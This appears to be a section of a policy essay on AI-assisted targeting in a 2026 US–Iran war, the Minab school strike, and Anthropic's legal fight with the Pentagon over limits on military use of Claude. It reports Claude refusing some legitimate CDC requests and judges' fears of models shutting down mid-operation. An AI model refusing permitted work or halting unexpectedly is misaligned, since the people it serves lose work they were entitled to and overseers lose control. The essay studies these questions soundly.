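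The sum leaves out work done before the war. The United States has kept lists of targets in Iran for decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that staff choose fixed sites like military bases long in advance, and that reviewers normally recheck them in the last 24 to 48 hours. Planners could therefore have spread those 333 hours over months. But an early review goes out of date, and three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again. Planners had also added hundreds of new locations in the final weeks.

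Reviewing each of the month's 13,000 targets for 20 minutes would have taken about 4,300 hours, which 18 people could have covered by working eight-hour shifts every day. A proper review needs several specialists and often takes longer, so the true number of staff would have been some multiple of 18, but still small for a headquarters running a war. If reviewers lacked time, it was mostly because their superiors had chosen the pace and the staffing.

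There can be good reasons to strike quickly. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. A missile launcher may drive away within the hour, and Khamenei might have left for a bunker. But a commander usually loses much less by waiting a day for a new photograph of a building, which can't move. By July, O'Connor reports, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

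### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The staff had already heard about the bombing of Tehran and were calling parents to pick up their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father picked up his son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

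Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 and at times 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered it to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian harm, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The two later counts are close, and Airwars checked the official names against other sources, so a total of just under 160 is much better supported than the early figures.

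The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. American records were not updated to show the change.

| Date | What satellites could see | What US target records contained |
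|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | A wall and separate entrances | A military site |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area | A military site |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | A military site |
| 2019 | The same, and an analyst noticed | A military site, because the analyst's note went into another system |
| February 2026 | A school in daily use | A military site |

The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder. Staff later reviewed the building several times but never corrected its entry. Senator Tim Kaine's office complained in a letter that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. These reviews seem to have had the same defect as the police lineups that followed a facial recognition match. A reviewer who only compares a target with the database can't discover that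 the database is wrong.

The age of the pictures is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. The pitch and painted walls were already there by then, and the 2019 analyst evidently recognised the site as a school. If the date is right, targeting staff had a picture of a school and either didn't examine it closely or didn't recognise what it showed.

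### Fewer people to object

Most of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's own inquiry comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's September report. The inquiry blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence.

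Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 people. At Central Command the team reportedly shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. But a US official told PBS that the Central Command cut was two-thirds, which would leave three or four people, and a Central Command spokesman quoted by TribLIVE denied that only one person had the job.

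These offices did work directly relevant to Minab. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped work on updating the no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other protected sites. If a school was on that list, people checking targets would have had a second chance to notice it, whatever the target database contained.

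The 2025 cuts removed people who might have caught the error in time, but they didn't cause it. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system since 2019. Between late 2022, when Congress created the centre, and the cuts, the Pentagon had more people working on civilian harm, and none of them found the mistake. Bryant himself said it was well known that the no-strike list was out of date.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It raised no alert about Minab, and they may have taken the lack of an alert to mean the intelligence was sound. If so, they made an error of omission, which a mistaken belief about what the system checks is enough to cause. The experiments with West Point cadets couldn't measure errors of this kind.

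### Stale intelligence or AI

Many people blamed AI in the first weeks after the strike, but Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the humans who had compiled the target lists. In Albergotti's account, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and people had designated the Minab compound in advance. A former senior defence official also told the Post he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a list. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite pictures would have revealed the school.

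This is probably right about where the mistake began. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The Maven figure is often quoted, but the data are old and measure how well software recognises a truck or a tank in a picture. They aren't relevant to Minab, because the missiles there hit the building listed as a target in the records.

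However, Albergotti wrote in March, before Bloomberg reported on the inquiry, and "humans, not AI" is a strange way to divide the blame. Nobody would have bombed the school if the database had been correct, with or without Maven. But the AI may have made the bombing more likely by shortening the time in which someone could object. Without Maven, planners would have had to build the target list by hand from the same faulty database. They might have reached Minab a week later, after someone had noticed a parent's video or a new photograph, or they might have bombed the school anyway.

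Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. That is a defensible description of what the company was selling, but some of the people using Maven didn't know that Palantir wasn't responsible for either.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors. He thinks militaries could have had software that looks for signs of civilians, but they rarely ask for it. This was not technically hard by the standards of 2026, since a system that can rank a thousand targets can also search the web for each address.

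### The UN mission's finding

In September a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that missed the naval base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the news site Antiwar.com, summarised the mission as concluding that America had "intentionally targeted" a school building. The mission's finding was narrower, because someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school.

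The mission made the same finding about a second strike that day, in which missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd and killed 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike. A White House spokesperson said the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department, which accuses the council of anti-American bias, said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither addressed where the missiles were aimed. The mission agrees on this with the American officials who told reporters that the building had been on a target list.

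Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that even an honest mistake at Minab would break the law of armed conflict, because attackers must take all feasible precautions and the military clearly hadn't. The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes in 1988, whereas the military at Minab had ten years of satellite pictures, a correct note from its own analyst and the choice of when to start the war. It is hard to argue that one more check wasn't feasible, and AI makes it harder, since software that cuts hours of work to minutes also makes checking faster.

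The law is less clear about who should answer for the failure. The New York Times (2026) reported that the coding Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school a military target, and that many officers would have been responsible for verifying it. The commander who approved the strike may have relied in good faith on the agency, the agency on an old entry, and other staff on Maven. Sparrow worried about weapons so independent that nobody could be held responsible for what they did. The weapon at Minab did what people told it to do, but responsibility is still hard to assign because so many people had a small share in the decision.

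### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts get more public information, of the kind found in maps and business listings, and staff must do more to update planned targets before a strike.

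These changes address the right problem. They treat the database as possibly wrong and put a check before approval, when a commander can still act on it. But they also make staff more dependent on Maven. Before Minab, some people wrongly believed that Maven would warn them about bad intelligence. Now it sometimes will, which gives them better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike. Whether the changes are an improvement overall depends on how many bad entries Maven misses, a figure the military hasn't released.

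Testers could plant known errors among real cases to test Maven, just as they could to test police reviewers. They could take several hundred sites whose use has changed, leave the old labels in place and count how many of those labels Maven flags. They should then count how many of the rest a human reviewer catches, to see whether people are still checking the labels.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school, someone has to enter the correction in those databases, or the next planner who uses a different tool will find the old label, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

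### One case and thirteen thousand targets

The United States had human approval, legal review and a trained staff when it bombed a school in Minab that anyone could have found on Google Earth. The case refutes the common reassurance that these safeguards are enough to prevent such a strike. It also shows in detail how the failure happened, which no survey or laboratory experiment could do.

The Minab strike can't show how often such mistakes happen. If one target in 1,000 had been as wrong as Minab, US forces would have hit about 13 such sites in the first month. If Minab was the only one, they did better than most armies ever have. Outsiders can't tell which is true, partly because the military hasn't looked. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) reports that Cooper told a senator his command wasn't investigating any reports of civilian casualties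 apart from Minab. Lewis thinks the risk depends more on this kind of neglect than on whether a human or a machine decides, because an army that never checks the results can't know whether its tools are helping.

As with police facial recognition, nobody has published a count of the mistakes that reviewers caught in time, and there is no comparable campaign without AI to measure this one against. People made similar mistakes with slower methods. In August 2021, American analysts followed a car through Kabul by drone for about eight hours, decided the driver was a terrorist, and approved a missile strike that killed ten civilians. They had live video and were not rushed the way planners were in February 2026.

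The official response to Minab has been slower than the response to Kabul. The Pentagon admitted the Kabul error in less than a month, as the Associated Press points out. In 1988 the Navy released a redacted report on the Vincennes within seven weeks. Nine months after Minab, the inquiry's report is still secret, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. Cooper has said only that the explosion "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that he hadn't read the report and didn't think "it was us". The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, according to Shalev (2026), *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

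Because of this silence, we don't know basic facts about the strike. One person told the Post that the building had been listed as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot nearby, so it isn't clear what the planners thought they were bombing. We also don't know whether Maven proposed the site or only ranked it, who last opened the file, how long they spent on it or what picture they saw. Iran already knows which building the missiles hit, and the Pentagon could answer these questions without describing any current operation.

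## The dispute over whether an AI company may limit military use

Governments, courts and legislatures set most of the limits on military AI, but in 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set two by contract. Its language model Claude was part of Maven, the platform that helped American forces choose targets in Iran. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by banning Claude from its systems as a security risk. Two federal courts have since issued opposite rulings on the ban.

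### What Anthropic refused and what it allowed

Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them and the necessary guardrails didn't exist. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, and said that where it was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. His example was the personal data that agencies buy without a warrant, which AI can assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

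If models became reliable enough and came with proper safeguards, Anthropic would have no stated reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons. Its limit on mass surveillance would matter more as models improved, because better models make such surveillance easier.

The company allowed far more military uses than it refused. The Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei described partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine as vital to defending democracy. The terms for military users also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

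The two limits were written into a usage policy, and nothing in the software enforced them. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a forbidden use. The military version of the model recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't read them. If an agency had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, the company would probably have found out only through a leak.

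For about two years the Pentagon accepted these terms without calling them a risk. In that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

### From a contract to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

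On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

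The two threats were less contradictory than Amodei said. He argued that one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential, but an air force with only one supplier of an engine part may badly need the part and also fear that the supplier will stop delivering it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The next day, American forces used Maven to help them attack Iran.

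Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, put the case against the company in writing afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In his account, it grew further when the company turned hostile in the press and its leaders questioned a use of Claude during military operations.

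The "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The company may have meant to be flexible, but a commander with missiles ten minutes away has no time to phone a supplier. The arrangement would also have involved Anthropic in operational decisions, and Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should make those.

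Michael's complaint that Anthropic questioned a military operation is weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account of the later appeal, cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it.

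Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts had to decide whether the government could label the company a security risk and keep it out of other contractors' military work. Neither case was about whether the Pentagon had to buy Claude. Amodei had said the department was free to choose another supplier, and Judge Rita Lin in California agreed.

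| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
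| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | 27 August: struck down the designation | 25 September: left the exclusion in place |

The courts split partly because the two laws' definitions differ. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law, but found the 2018 law broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to behave in certain ways, even if its intentions are noble.

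Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems better. Every AI company trains its models, and nearly every model refuses some requests, so under the majority's reading almost any AI company could count as a risk. The secretary could then choose which companies to exclude. A defender of the ruling could answer that officials need this freedom because they can't prove what a supplier will do next year, and that Congress chose the words "any person".

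The two courts considered largely the same events but reached opposite conclusions on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited Hegseth's post accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo in which Michael counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

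Each conclusion leaves something unexplained. Hegseth threatened the designation as the penalty for not signing on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that signing would have prevented it, though newspapers had already been covering the quarrel for weeks. But a disagreement over a contract term doesn't explain why Michael complained about the press in his memo, or why he was still seeking a deal with a company he had just called an "unacceptable national security threat".

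The courts also differed on procedure. Lin found no emergency that could excuse designating Anthropic before hearing from it. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly, and noted that Anthropic later saw the evidence and replied. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Hegseth rejected that reply on 3 June, and that Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its position.

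Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had emerged by early December. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's systems, while Lin's ruling lets other agencies use it.

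Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise, which is a separate question from whether the designation was lawful.

### Who should decide

The strongest objection to the limits is that voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

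This objection applies whatever the limits are. People who support Anthropic's two limits might oppose another company's, such as a refusal to let its software help defend a particular ally. Anthropic replies that it never objected to a particular operation and only declined to sell Claude for two kinds of use. That reply is convincing before a war, when the Pentagon can look for other suppliers, but less so during one, when replacing a supplier takes months.

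Suppliers commonly set technical limits on how their products are used. A manufacturer that tells an army not to fly its helicopter above 6,000 metres isn't taking over the army's command. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is partly of this kind. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from understanding how Anthropic's models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military expertise.

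However, knowing where a product fails is a better reason to warn the buyer than to prohibit a use. As Sparrow argued, an army that ignores the manufacturer's warning takes on the risk. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude on the kinds of task it has in mind, so Anthropic isn't the only one with relevant knowledge. The case for refusing outright depends on the people the weapon might kill by mistake, who have no say in whether the army follows the warning.

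The surveillance limit is mostly a political judgement, so the objection that elected officials should make it is stronger here. But a use can be lawful without any elected body having approved it. Congress has never decided that agencies should use AI to build profiles from purchased data; it just hasn't forbidden them to. American policy doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons either. So the Pentagon could have promised to obey the law and still been free to do much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

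### Whether the supplier could sabotage its own model

The government also argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic to leave the software alone. Michael first warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has a copy, and the government's lawyers stopped claiming otherwise.

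Anthropic would still train the next version. The Pentagon can test it and decline to install it, but can't keep using an old model for ever, which the appeals court described as relying on AI "trapped in amber". A test may also miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation.

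The nearest thing to an example in the record is a mild case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of malice. The episode does show that a company's safety training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

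But any supplier's model could do the same. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that the difference was trust. At a hearing in May, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictable software and a distrusted vendor were together enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Other officials seem to have trusted the company more. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. An agency might reasonably accept a risk in a cybersecurity tool that it wouldn't accept in targeting, but the designation didn't distinguish between such uses.

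The government could have adopted a narrower rule than excluding Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This rule directly addresses the danger of such interference, including by suppliers who accept every contract term. If it had existed in March, the remaining argument for excluding Anthropic would have been that the company might secretly break it.

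### The uses the limits left out

Anthropic's limits would not have protected the school at Minab. The strike did not involve surveillance of Americans, and it was not fully autonomous because a commander approved the targets. The limits also would not prevent strikes in which an officer approved each name on a list after 20 seconds.

Villar objects that a red line at full autonomy makes a person's authorisation look like the main safeguard. In Villar's view, armed forces adopt decision-support software partly because a human signature reassures the public that somebody took care, whether or not that person knew enough to judge the target. Anthropic's wording is open to this criticism because Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely". That definition might allow a weapon system in which one operator nominally watches fifty drones.

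The limit still has some use, because it covers weapons that give nobody a chance to stop even an obvious mistake. A supplier would find it hard to go much further, though. Anthropic could have asked for a minimum review time or regular reports of errors, but it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had to take the Pentagon's word for both. An inspector inside the department could check the logs.

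### Other suppliers and Congress

A company can withhold only its own product. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, its chief technology officer said, and it expected to move the rest within weeks. In a January order, Hegseth asked every new supplier to accept any lawful use, so Anthropic's refusal may have changed which model the Pentagon uses but not what the Pentagon is allowed to do with it.

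OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal post that leaked. He later apologised for the tone of the post and said it didn't reflect his considered views. Amodei was writing in anger about a rival, so his post is weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted. If the layer is software that blocks certain requests, it could enforce a limit that Anthropic's contract could only state. It would also be more likely to make a model stop working during an operation, as the appeals court feared.

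Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the big suppliers all insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would find those limits much harder to avoid. But a few companies would then be setting military policy together, which would strengthen Thayer's objection.

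A law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and Congress would have voted for it. The Senate committee's draft defence bill partly overlaps with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons but, unlike that limit, would let the Pentagon use a language model in a weapon that met the bill's conditions. The House draft covers the targeting software that Anthropic's limits left out.

The 2024 House bill on purchased data was narrower than a ban on mass surveillance, but it would have been easier to enforce because a judge would have seen each request before the agency got the data. Anthropic, by contrast, had no way of knowing what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.
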